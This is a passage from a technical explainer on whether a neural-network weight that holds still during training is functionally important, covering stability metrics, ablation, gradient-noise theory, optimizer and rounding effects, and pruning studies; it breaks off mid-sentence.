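# Is a weight's stability during training evidence of its functional importance?

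## What do "stable" and "important" mean for a single weight?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and repeats this layer by layer to produce an output. For a language model, the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Large language models have billions of weights. Training sets them all automatically, and nobody specifies what any single weight is for.

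Researchers who want to understand or edit a neural network need a way to find the weights that matter. One method that takes little computation is to look at how the weights moved during training. A weight that hardly changes may be one the network depends on, because any move raises the error and training pushes the weight back. But it is about as plausible that the weight stays still because nothing in the training data pushed it to move. Deciding between these explanations takes experiments and also definitions, because "stable" and "important" can each refer to several quantities, which often give conflicting results.

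### How training moves a weight

Training starts from random weights. At each step the training program runs the network on a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that is high when the outputs are wrong. It then computes the gradient, which has one entry per weight: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. One step of gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its own entry:

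new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. Each step uses a different batch, so part of every gradient is noise, and weights keep jittering even when there is little left to learn.

Most language models are trained with a modified rule, AdamW. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient, so that weights with large and small gradients take steps of similar size. It also shrinks weights slightly towards zero at each step. This shrinkage, called weight decay, is separate from the gradient step, as Loshchilov and Hutter proposed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017).

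How far a weight moves during training depends on the optimizer as well as on the weight. Under an Adam-type rule, a step moves a weight by about the learning rate, however small its gradient, so a weight that barely affects the loss can still move. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer et al., 2026) describes AdamW as the de facto standard for large language models, but adds that a newer optimizer, Muon, can outperform it at scale. The flagship model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses Muon for most of its parts and AdamW for the rest, such as the embeddings and the prediction head.

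Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on example answers, and reinforcement learning then rewards outputs that score well on a test or match a preference. Along the way, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at one moment. Most studies of weight movement compare these checkpoints.

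### Five measures of stability

Stability is measured over some stretch of training, and a weight can be stable over one stretch but not another. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after each fine-tuning stage. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged.

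"Unchanged" here meant a difference of at most 0.00001 in bfloat16, a compact number format. Neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.004 apart just above 0.5, but about 0.00006 apart just above 0.01. Rounding is therefore more likely to erase a small update to a large weight than the same update to a small one, which by itself can make large weights look stable.

Weights move in phases during pretraining. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) tracks how far weight matrices are from their starting values in the Pythia models, a public suite with 142 evenly spaced checkpoints per model. In the feed-forward layers, that distance rises quickly, peaks between checkpoints 20 and 40, and then falls or levels off. Some layers are further from their starting values a quarter of the way through training than at the end.

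Suppose a weight has the values w₀, w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄ at five checkpoints. Its net displacement is |w₄ − w₀|, and its path length is the sum of the absolute changes between consecutive checkpoints. Path length is never smaller than net displacement, and it grows as checkpoints get closer together, because widely spaced checkpoints miss back-and-forth movement.

A weight's path length can be far greater than its net displacement. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) measured one layer of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming code, at a constant learning rate of 0.0003. If each weight moves about that far per step, 1,000 steps make a path of 0.3. Independent random steps would mostly cancel, leaving a net displacement of about 0.0003 × √1000, or 0.0095. The measured displacement was 0.51 to 0.67 times that, so the path was roughly fifty times as long as the net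 displacement. Mukherjee and colleagues found an extreme case in one reinforcement learning run, where 8% of the weights received updates that cancelled out, leaving no net displacement. Another 72% never received an update, and 20% received consistent ones.

Late variance is a weight's average squared distance from its own mean over the final checkpoints, when the loss has nearly levelled off. It distinguishes a weight that moves far and then settles from one that never settles. *Introspection* (2017), an early per-weight study, measured how widely each weight's values spread over all of training in small image networks. Most weights in those networks oscillated very little, while a very small subset changed massively.

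A weight has sign persistence if it is still on the same side of zero as at initialization. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) define the flip ratio as the share of weights whose current sign differs from their initial one. In a language model they trained from scratch, the ratio rose early and then typically stayed well below one half. To flip, a weight must pass close to zero, which is rare and became rarer as they scaled models from about 30 million to over 10 billion weights. The surviving signs look statistically like coin tosses because they were set at random at initialization. Sign persistence on its own is therefore weak evidence that a weight encodes anything learned in training, and nearly every weight in a large model has it.

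Rank persistence is how little a weight's position changes during training when all the weights in its group are sorted, usually by magnitude (absolute value). *Train-by-Reconnect* (2020) instead sorts signed values within each weight vector. It also shows a weakness of the measure, since ranks changed more after a penalty on large weights squeezed the values together. The usual summary for a whole group is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies it to blocks of layers, ordered by how strongly skipping each one affects the model. The median correlation was 0.906 between adjacent checkpoints and 0.675 between those four checkpoints apart, even though the size of the effects kept changing.

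Researchers already routinely use several of these quantities for layers and whole models. For example, *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) includes distance to initialization, cumulative path length and path straightness among its checkpoint statistics. An example with invented numbers shows that these measures can give very different results for single weights.

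| Checkpoint | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.91 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

| Measure | A | B | C | Most stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Net displacement | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.10 | A |
| Path length | 1.38 | 0.82 | 0.28 | C |
| Late variance (last three checkpoints) | 0.027 | 0.00002 | 0.0016 | B |
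| Sign changes | 0 | 0 | 3 | A and B |
| Magnitude rank, start to end | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 | 3 to 3 | C |

Weight A swings widely and happens to end where it began. B makes one long move and then stops. C fluctuates around zero, and its path is short mainly because C is small. In *Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change*, Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2020) divide each change in a layer by the layer's size just before the change. Applying the same correction to these three weights makes C's path the longest instead of the shortest.

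### Four tests of importance

A weight's functional importance is its causal effect on the loss or the outputs, measured by changing the weight and seeing how much they change. There are at least four ways to change it. Deleting the weight sets it to zero. Nudging moves it by a small amount. Resetting returns it to its value before training. Retraining without the weight holds it at zero or at its starting value and lets all the others adjust.

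These measure different things, as we can see with the same three weights. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss, and the loss rises as a parabola when any one weight moves away from its final value. Moving a weight by a distance d then raises the loss by ½hd², where h is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises. Let h be 10 for A, 2 for B and 100 for C.

| Rise in loss | A | B | C |
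| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudge by 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Delete | 1.35 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Reset | 0.002 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

C is the most important weight if we measure importance by nudging, A if we measure it by deletion, and B if we measure it by resetting. Retraining the network without each weight could change the order again. If another weight can replace A's function, training without A barely hurts performance, and A ranks last instead of first.

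In the reset row, the distance d is exactly the weight's net displacement, so resetting a weight that ended where it began changes nothing, whatever the network uses that weight for. If a study measured stability by net displacement and importance by resetting, its choice of measures would partly determine its result.

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) ran several of these tests on whole layers of image classifiers. In a small network for handwritten digits, they could reset any layer except the first to its starting values with little harm, but replacing any layer with fresh random values reduced accuracy to chance. The network evidently needed the later layers' particular starting values, even though it could do without the changes training had made to them. A weight can therefore be essential even if training leaves it unchanged, because the rest of the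 network has adapted to it. In the same network, the harm from resetting a layer was not obviously related to how far the layer had moved during training.

In their results on ImageNet, a large photo-classification benchmark, two of the retraining tests ranked in opposite orders on networks of different depths. They trained each network with most of its residual blocks (groups of layers with a bypass around them) either frozen at their starting values or removed. In the 50-layer network, the error rate was 44.4% with the blocks frozen and 41.5% with them removed. In the 152-layer network, it was 35.8% with the blocks frozen and again 41.5% with them removed.

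### Redundant parts and rare inputs

The parabolas above treat each weight as if it acted alone. Now imagine a unit that switches on when the sum of two weights exceeds 0.8, and let both weights equal 1. Deleting either one changes nothing, and deleting both switches the unit off for good. One-at-a-time ablation would score both weights at zero, although the function depends entirely on the pair. (Ablation is the general word for removing or replacing part of a trained network and measuring what changes.)

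Real networks behave this way to some degree. Zhang and colleagues found that layers that could safely be reset one at a time generally could not be reset together, although they could reset about half at once by choosing the layers carefully. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated one attention layer in language models and observed another compensating for it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports partial compensation for many individual attention heads in later layers.

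Researchers disagree about what "compensation" is. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that some later components already work against a component's signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal therefore also removes the opposition, and nothing new switches on. On this account, zero ablation, replacement by an average and replacement by a value from another input are different doses of one intervention, and their results are hard to compare unless the dose is measured. The paper also reports that, at low doses, disturbing two neurons that share a signal moved the later components by more than the sum of the effects of disturbing each alone. Whichever account is right, a low score from a single ablation is weak evidence that a component is useless.

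Averaging over inputs also hides importance. If only one input in 10,000 uses a weight, and deleting it raises the loss on that input by 5, the average loss rises by just 0.0005. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a similar effect in OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights. They removed components of the weight matrices along which the loss, averaged over data, curves least. Each component is a pattern across a whole matrix, so this did not test single weights. Logical reasoning stayed at 95% to 106% of its original level, but recitation of memorized text fell to between 3% and 16%. Accuracy on factual questions about the least common relations, such as who runs which company, fell by as much as 78%. Their explanation is that each memorized item depends sharply on its own direction, and these directions differ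 so much between items that the average loss looks flat.

Pruning, which sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero, has the same limitation. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) reports that pruned image networks kept nearly all their overall accuracy but became less accurate on infrequent kinds of example. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026), by Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, reports that in medical images, performance generally fell earlier and further on rare conditions than on common ones. This happened under four pruning methods, including one that picked weights at random, so the problem does not come only from a poor score. A claim that a weight is unimportant should therefore specify which inputs it applies to.

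### What would count as evidence

Agrawal and colleagues assume that weights which barely change over a set of epochs (passes through the data) are converging to their optimum. They do not test this assumption by ablation, and even if it is true, it does not show that these weights are important, because a weight that has no effect on the loss is at its optimum at any value.

Stability is predictive evidence of importance, the weakest useful kind, if stable weights are important more often than other weights from the same network. Wilam's study includes a small test of this, using the 5% of neurons that respond most to a given piece of Python grammar. At the end of pretraining, removing these neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) more than removing a random set of the same size, so they mattered as a group. But the distance their rows of weights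 moved was within 1.4% of the distance for random rows in the same layer. In this test, which covered one layer of one model and measured rows rather than single weights, net displacement carried almost no information about which neurons mattered.

Evidence that stability predicts importance is also far from enough to show that a particular stable weight is important. If one weight in 10,000 is important, and stable weights are five times as likely to be important as weights overall, 1,999 of every 2,000 stable weights are still unimportant.

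The harder requirement is that stability should add evidence once magnitude is known, meaning that among weights of similar magnitude, the stable ones are more often important. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 weights are large and 900 are small. Half of the large weights and 2% of the small ones are important. 90 of the large weights and 300 of the small ones are stable, and within each group stability is unrelated to importance. Then 51 of the 390 stable weights are important (13%), compared with 17 of the 610 others (3%). Stability predicts importance here only because large weights are more often stable, so it adds nothing for someone who already knows the magnitudes.

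Magnitude is the easiest alternative to stability to compute, and using it assumes that small weights contribute little. Gradient saliency multiplies a weight by its gradient to estimate how much deleting it would change the loss. Fisher information averages the squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's outputs to approximate curvature. Two other scores were designed for pruning: SNIP applies gradient saliency before training on the task, and GraSP gives higher scores to weights whose removal would hurt gradient flow in later training. The signal-to-noise ratio divides a weight's average value by its standard deviation, so it combines magnitude with stability. All of these except the signal-to-noise ratio need only one copy of the weights and, at most, some data, while a stability measure needs checkpoints from during training.

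## Does the mathematics of training predict that important weights hold still?

The idea that important weights hold still rests on a physical analogy. When a bowl is shaken, a ball inside it moves less if the bowl is narrow. Likewise, if the loss rises steeply on both sides of a weight's best value, the gradient pushes the weight back quickly, so the weight should fluctuate less. A few lines of algebra turn this analogy into an exact formula. The formula supports the idea only if the noise in the gradient is equally strong for every weight, and in neural networks it usually isn't.

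### One weight near its best value

Suppose again that the loss is a parabola with curvature h, written ½h(w − w\*)² for a weight whose best value is w\*. The true gradient is then h(w − w\*). Each batch adds a random error to it, with mean zero and variance s². If e is the distance w − w\* and η is the learning rate, one step of gradient descent gives

new e = (1 − ηh)e − η × noise

Each step shrinks the old distance and adds fresh noise. The variance V of the distance is therefore multiplied by (1 − ηh)² and then grows by η²s². Once the fluctuations have settled, V is the same before and after a step:

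V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²s²

Solving for V gives the late variance:

V = ηs² / (h(2 − ηh))

This holds while ηh is between 0 and 2. Above 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away than it started, so the weight diverges. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) derives the general version for many weights and reports 10,000 simulations of the one-weight case with h = 1. The measured variance matched the formula, including its growth without limit as ηh approached 2.

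When ηh is small, V is close to ηs²/(2h). If the noise s² is the same for every weight, a weight with ten times the curvature has a tenth of the late variance. This is the mathematical case for treating stability as evidence of one kind of importance, which is how much the loss rises when a weight is nudged by a small fixed amount. That rise depends only on h, so the weights that vary least are the ones where a nudge raises the loss most.

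Deleting a weight costs ½hw\*², which also depends on the weight's size. Let weight P have curvature 10 and value 0.01, and let weight Q have curvature 1 and value 1. P has a tenth of Q's late variance, but deleting P raises the loss by 0.0005 and deleting Q raises it by 0.5. Stability ranks these two in the wrong order. Dividing the squared mean by the variance corrects this:

w\*²/V ≈ 2hw\*²/(ηs²) = (4/(ηs²)) × ½hw\*²

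With constant noise, the factor 4/(ηs²) is the same for every weight, so the ratio ranks weights exactly by how much deleting them would increase the loss. The square root of this ratio is the signal-to-noise ratio. The theory therefore justifies using the signal-to-noise ratio, but not stability alone, to choose which weights to delete.

Even with constant noise, the sharpest weights (those with the highest curvature, h) are an exception, because the late variance is lowest at h = 1/η and rises again beyond that. With η = 0.01, a weight with curvature 199 fluctuates exactly as much as one with curvature 1. Such high curvatures do occur. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes how gradient descent on the full dataset raises the largest curvature until it reaches 2/η, a regime known as the edge of stability.

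### The Bayesian form

Bayesian methods replace the single best value of a weight with a distribution over plausible values. If the loss is the average negative log-probability of N training examples, this distribution is roughly normal near w\*, with variance 1/(Nh). The squared mean divided by the variance is then Nhw\*², which is 2N times the increase in loss from deleting the weight. This version needs no assumption about gradient noise, because curvature sets the width of the distribution directly.

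*Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (Graves, 2011) and *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015) put this into practice. Both methods train a mean and a standard deviation for each weight and use the ratio between them to choose which weights to prune. The next section discusses the results.

In these methods, the training procedure learns the standard deviation. A standard deviation computed from ordinary checkpoints instead measures how far the weight moved. With constant noise and a learning rate of 2/(Ns²), the two agree when ηh is small. Whether they agree in a real network depends on where the noise comes from.

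### Noise that grows with curvature

The simplest possible network has one weight, w, and predicts wx for an input x. Its loss on an example with the correct answer y is ½(wx − y)², so the gradient for that example is (wx − y)x. The curvature of the average loss is the average of x². At the best w, the gradients average to zero but still differ between examples. If the size of the errors is unrelated to the size of x, the variance of the gradients is the average squared error times the average of x². Doubling every input therefore quadruples both the curvature and the gradient variance, so a narrower bowl comes with noisier gradients.

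For networks that output probabilities, the usual argument uses the Fisher information. Near a minimum, the gradient noise is roughly the average squared gradient divided by the batch size, and the average squared gradient equals the curvature if the model's probabilities match the data. Liu and colleagues use this approximation but call it somewhat crude. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves, for the model it studies, that noise variance in any direction is proportional to curvature up to constant factors.

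If s² = ch for some constant c, the formula becomes V = ηc/(2 − ηh). The h that made sharp weights hold still has cancelled out. These are the late variances for a learning rate of 0.01:

| Noise | h = 1 | h = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant (s² = 1) | 0.0050 | 0.0001 |
| Proportional to curvature (s² = h) | 0.0050 | 0.0100 |

The sharper weight has about a fiftieth of the other's variance if the noise is constant, but twice the other's variance if the noise is proportional. The doubling comes from the large ηh of the sharper weight, which is 1. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the two variances under proportional noise would differ by only half a percent.

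Proportional noise also undermines the signal-to-noise ratio. If every weight has nearly the same variance, the ratio ranks weights by magnitude alone. Computing it from hundreds of stored checkpoints would then reveal no more than the final checkpoint does.

The fluctuations of training also fail to match the Bayesian width. Liu and colleagues worked out which learning rate brings them closest to the Bayesian distribution when noise is proportional to curvature. For small learning rates and small batches, the best learning rate gives every weight the variance that would be correct for a weight of average curvature. If two weights have curvatures of 1 and 100, both get a variance of 1/(50.5N), while the correct values are 1/N and 1/(100N).

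The noise may grow faster than the curvature. In *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) fitted the noise in fully connected layers of small networks to a power law, h^γ, where h is the curvature. For networks trained with squared error, γ was close to 1. For cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, it was higher, reaching about 1.4. Their theory limits γ to between 1 and 2.

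They explain that curvature is an average over examples, whereas noise depends on the average of each example's squared curvature. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 on every example, and another has a curvature of 100 on one example in a hundred and zero on the rest. Both have an average curvature of 1, but the average squares are 1 and 100. With γ = 1.4, η = 0.01 and c = 1, the variance formula gives a late variance of 0.063 at h = 100, more than twelve times the value at h = 1. In that case, a still weight would be more likely to have low curvature.

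### Measurements in sharp and flat directions

Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, found such a reversal in experiments. Their main network classified handwritten digits and had two hidden layers of 50 units each. After the loss had nearly levelled off, they recorded the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers at every step for 10 epochs. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The weights drifted steadily along the first direction and wandered at random along the others. With the first direction excluded, 35 directions held about 90% of the variance.

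For each direction, Feng and Tu measured the flatness F, the distance the weights could move before the loss rose to e (about 2.7) times its minimum. The variance along a direction was roughly proportional to F⁻⁴, so a valley half as wide had about sixteen times the variance. For a parabola with curvature h, F² is proportional to 1/h, so the variance grew roughly as the square of the curvature. The constant-noise formula instead predicts that variance falls as curvature rises. They reported the same inverse relation between variance and flatness for other networks, another dataset and other optimizers, including Adam.

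The noise law alone cannot explain a relation this steep. Late variance proportional to h² would require γ = 3, but Zhang, Yang and Tu derived an upper limit of 2. Feng and Tu's own theory also predicted too shallow a relation, F⁻² instead of F⁻⁴. They suggested that its simplifying assumptions were probably responsible.

Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found another cause in how programs draw batches. Most programs use each example once per epoch. The noise must sum to nearly zero over an epoch, because the batches together make up the full dataset. If noise in the first of four batches pushes a weight by +3, noise in the other three must push it by about −3 in total. This hardly matters in a sharp direction, since the gradient undoes each push within about 1/(ηh) steps, before the cancelling pushes arrive. In a flat direction the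 first push lasts long enough for the later ones to cancel it, so the weight moves less.

Their theory predicts that variance late in training is proportional to curvature up to a crossover value of 3(1 − β)/(ηM), and doesn't depend on curvature above it. Here η is the learning rate, M is the number of batches per epoch, and β is the momentum, the share of each step that carries over into the next.

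Kühn and Rosenow tested this on an image classifier with about 137,000 weights. They trained it for 100 epochs, recorded its weights for another 20 at a constant learning rate, and subtracted the steady drift. With momentum β = 0.9, M = 1,000 batches per epoch and learning rate η = 0.0007, the crossover curvature is about 0.43. Among the 5,000 sharpest directions, those above the crossover had roughly equal variances. Below it, variance grew as curvature to the power 1.08, where the theory predicts 1. Kühn and Rosenow say that Feng and Tu's method, which finds directions from a short recording of the weights, produced significant artifacts. A larger M lowers the crossover, so the drop in variance below it should affect fewer directions in a language model that sees most of its text only once.

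The inverse relation also has a cause inside the network, the coupling between layers. In a deep network, each layer's weights multiply signals that other layers have already scaled, so how the loss changes with one layer's weights depends on the weights in the others. Gross, Raulf and Räth (2024), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, analysed networks without nonlinear functions, trained on artificial data. The inverse relation appeared with two layers but not with one, and it required the coupling. These networks are simple enough for exact calculation, so the analysis shows that coupling can produce the relation, but not how much it contributes in a large nonlinear model.

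Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks*, question the finding itself. They calculated curvature from the measured noise and variance, using the many-weight version of the small-ηh formula. In a similar digit network, the directions with the most variance had the lowest calculated curvature, the reverse of Feng and Tu's result. They suspect that Feng and Tu measured flatness over too wide a region to describe the bottom of the valley. But because they assume the formula holds, their method can't test it independently.

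| Assumption or result | How late variance changes with curvature h |
| --- | --- |
| Constant noise | Falls as 1/h |
| Noise proportional to h | Nearly constant |
| Noise proportional to h^1.4 | Rises as h^0.4 |
| Kühn and Rosenow, flat directions | Rises as h |
| Feng and Tu, measured | Rises roughly as h² |

The first three rows assume small ηh. The relation between curvature and late variance changes sign from row to row, so we can't infer high curvature from low late variance without knowing which row applies.

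High curvature also doesn't identify every direction a network depends on. Kühn and Rosenow removed the part of their classifier's weights that lay along the 35 directions of highest curvature, and accuracy fell only from 63% to 54%. Removing the top 5,000 lowered it to 44%. Accuracy reached chance level, 10%, only after they removed about 7,000, so the network also depended on much flatter directions.

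### From directions to single weights

These measurements are of directions, which are combinations of many weights that change together in fixed proportions. A single weight usually contributes to many directions, and its variance is a weighted average of theirs, so a law that holds for directions may not hold for single weights.

Suppose two weights both equal 1, and the curvature of the loss is 100 when they rise together and 1 when one rises as the other falls. Each weight belongs equally to the two directions, so both weights have the same variance, whether sharp directions fluctuate more or less than flat ones. Measuring only single weights would therefore show no relation between curvature and variance.

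Coupling also changes what the signal-to-noise ratio estimates. Deleting one of these weights raises the loss by 25.25 if the other is held fixed, but by only 0.99 if the other can adjust. With constant noise and a small learning rate, the squared signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the smaller increase, because the flat direction contributes most of each weight's variance. The same holds for any number of weights in a quadratic valley. So even in the most favourable case, the ratio estimates how much the loss rises when the remaining weights are retrained after a deletion, rather than how much it rises from the deletion alone.

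### What AdamW changes

The derivation so far assumes plain gradient descent. Near a minimum, the root by which AdamW divides each weight's step is roughly s, since most of the gradient is noise. The weight's effective learning rate is then η/s, and for small steps its late variance becomes

V ≈ ηs/(2h)

*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives this form for Adam, which is AdamW without weight decay. If s² is proportional to h, the variance now falls as 1/√h. With η = 0.01 and s² = h, it is about 0.005 for a curvature of 1 and 0.0005 for a curvature of 100. Under AdamW, stability may therefore again be some evidence of importance. The squared signal-to-noise ratio would then be proportional to √h × w\*², which is between magnitude and the increase in loss from deleting the weight.

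Liu and colleagues instead assume that the noise comes from the weights' own fluctuations, so s grows in proportion to h and Adam's late variance doesn't depend on curvature. In experiments with Adam, however, Feng and Tu found more variance in sharp directions. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether variance rises or falls with curvature under Adam, the optimizer that most language models use.

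### Weights that hold still for other reasons

All these formulas describe weights that the gradient moves. The constant-noise argument also depends on a useless weight wandering. With h near zero, nothing pulls the weight back, so the same noise that other weights receive would carry it further and further away. Liu and colleagues point out that batch noise behaves differently. When the noise is proportional to curvature, a direction in which the loss is completely flat receives no noise, and the weights don't move in that direction.

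Dead units are the clearest example of weights that are stable but unimportant. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their summed input is negative. If the sum is negative for every training example, the unit always outputs zero, and the gradient is zero for every weight leading into it or out of it. None of these weights move, and deleting them all doesn't change the network's output on the training data.

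Rare tokens are a less clear-cut case. A language model stores a row of weights, called an embedding, for each token it can read. In models that keep these rows separate from the output weights, a row gets a gradient only when its token appears in the batch, so the row for a token that never appears keeps its random starting values. If a token appears once in a million, its row may hold still for almost all of training, yet the model needs that row whenever the token comes up.

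The noise can also disappear for all the weights at once. If a network fits every training example exactly, each example's gradient is zero at the solution, and so is the noise. Gross and colleagues show this for single-layer linear networks with more weights than examples. At such a solution, all the weights stop moving, regardless of how much each one contributes.

In very wide networks, nearly every weight stays close to its random starting value. If 100 weights with inputs of 1 contribute equally to changing an output by 1, each needs to move by 0.01. With 10,000 weights, each needs to move by only 0.0001. Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in small image networks in *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*. Before training, they set some weights to zero so that a layer's weight matrix displayed the letter "a". In a network with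 512 units per hidden layer, the letter was still legible after 1,000 epochs, and the network reached about the same loss as it did without the mark. Most weights changed very little or not at all, so a small net displacement would do little to distinguish important weights from unimportant ones.

Training schedules also make weights move less. The late variance is proportional to the learning rate when ηh is small, and developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Cutting it by a factor of 100 cuts every weight's late variance by about the same factor once the weights have settled. Comparing weights within the same stretch of training avoids part of this problem, but a weight may not have had time to settle where the curvature is low. Under plain gradient descent, a weight needs roughly 1/(ηh) steps to cover most of the distance to its best value. With η = 0.01,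 that is 100 steps for a curvature of 1 but 100,000 steps for a curvature of 0.001. The second weight can look stable when it is only halfway to its best value.

### Weight decay makes unneeded weights move

Weight decay supports treating stability as evidence of importance, because it steadily shrinks unneeded weights that receive no gradient. At each step, AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. A weight with no gradient changes only through this multiplication. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.99997, so after 100,000 steps such a weight has shrunk to 5% of its starting value, for example from 0.05 to 0.0025.

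A large weight that stays put must therefore be receiving gradients that oppose the decay, but these can be very weak. Because AdamW rescales gradients, a weight of 0.5 holds its position if its average gradient is just 5% of its typical gradient, and both could be tiny. A large, steady weight shows that the data consistently favour keeping it, but deleting it may still barely increase the loss.

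Stability also becomes less informative as training goes on. Once an unneeded weight has shrunk almost to zero, it becomes stable too, and only its magnitude distinguishes it from a large weight that the data maintain.

### Updates that rounding erases

Rounding to bfloat16 can make a large weight look stable even when the optimizer computes a nonzero update for it. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes this to the format's layout, which has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and only seven mantissa bits.

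Suppose the optimizer adds 0.000001 to a weight of 0.5 stored in bfloat16. The next bfloat16 value is about 0.0039 higher, so an increase must be larger than half of that, about 0.00195, to change the stored weight. This update is about 2,000 times too small, so the weight rounds back to 0.5. A thousand identical updates have no effect either, because the weight rounds back after each one. Near 0.0001, neighbouring values are only about 0.0000005 apart, so the same update moves a weight there by about two gaps.

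Rounding generally erases every update smaller than 1/512 of a weight's magnitude, and some updates up to 1/256 of it, according to *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026). In the action-generating part of SmolVLA, a robot-control model, an update of 0.00001 is too small to change 88% of the weights. Adam's steps are about as large as the learning rate, so a weight larger than 256 to 512 times the learning rate never moves.

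Developers usually avoid this by keeping a master copy of the weights in float32, a more precise format in which small updates can accumulate (*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, 2025). Another remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the result is correct on average. In one of that paper's pretraining experiments, it brought bfloat16 weights close to the performance of float32 weights.

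A master copy keeps small updates from being lost during training, but comparisons of bfloat16 checkpoints can still miss them. In the example above, the master weight has to rise by about 0.00195 before its bfloat16 copy changes, which takes almost 2,000 updates in the same direction. Until then, the weight looks unchanged in bfloat16 checkpoints, which is one reason reinforcement learning seems to leave so many weights untouched. If the learning rate is also falling, the bfloat16 copy can freeze while the optimizer keeps changing the master weights, as *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) describes.

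Rounding can stop large weights from changing, and deleting large weights also tends to harm the model more, so a study could find that stable weights are important when the number format had produced the stability. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, estimates that with a learning rate of 0.0001, ordinary bfloat16 training would erase typical updates to 35.2% of the feed-forward weights in the language model Qwen3-1.7B. Comparing weights of similar magnitude removes much of the bias caused by rounding, and measuring float32 master weights from a run that kept them prevents it. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) replaced the results of its earlier runs after finding that training without a master copy had biased their measured displacements.

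Rounding can erase weight decay. One step of decay shrinks a weight by the fraction ηλ, which is 0.00001 for a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay strength of 0.1. This is far below the 1/512 needed to survive rounding, and because decay is proportional to the weight, the same is true for large and small weights. If a program applies decay as a separate step and keeps no float32 copy of the weights, a weight with no gradient stays at its starting value for the whole run and looks as stable as one that the data hold in place.

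## What happened when weights were kept or removed according to how much they moved?

We can't tell from theory alone whether stable weights are important, because the prediction depends on the optimizer and on the noise in the gradient. A more direct approach is to rank a network's weights by how far they moved, delete some of them and measure the damage. Researchers have done this since at least 1990, mostly to make networks smaller. Most of them kept the weights that had moved furthest, although they should have kept those that moved least if stability is a sign of importance.

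### Deleting the weights that moved least

Bulín, Šmídl and Švec (2018), in *Towards Network Simplification for Low-Cost Devices by Removing Synapses*, trained six small networks to recognize ten spoken keywords, scored each weight by how far its final value was from its starting value, and deleted the weights with the lowest scores. They first deleted 75% of the weights and retrained the rest for up to 25 epochs. If accuracy fell below a chosen level, they restored the deleted weights and removed a smaller share. The largest recurrent network (a type that processes sound one moment at a time) shrank from 493,000 weights to 118,000, while its accuracy fell from 90.8% to 89.8%.

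With retraining, this network could do without three quarters of its weights. But Bulín and colleagues did not try deleting random weights or small weights for comparison, and networks often still work after random deletion too. Fladmark, Justesen and Sajjad (2023), in *Exploring the Performance of Pruning Methods in Neural Networks*, pruned a different network at random, and its accuracy began to decline steadily only after about 68% of the weights had been removed. So the keyword result may mean that the least-moved weights are unimportant in particular, or only that most of the network's weights are unimportant.

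Bulín and colleagues also describe an older score, which Karnin proposed in 1990:

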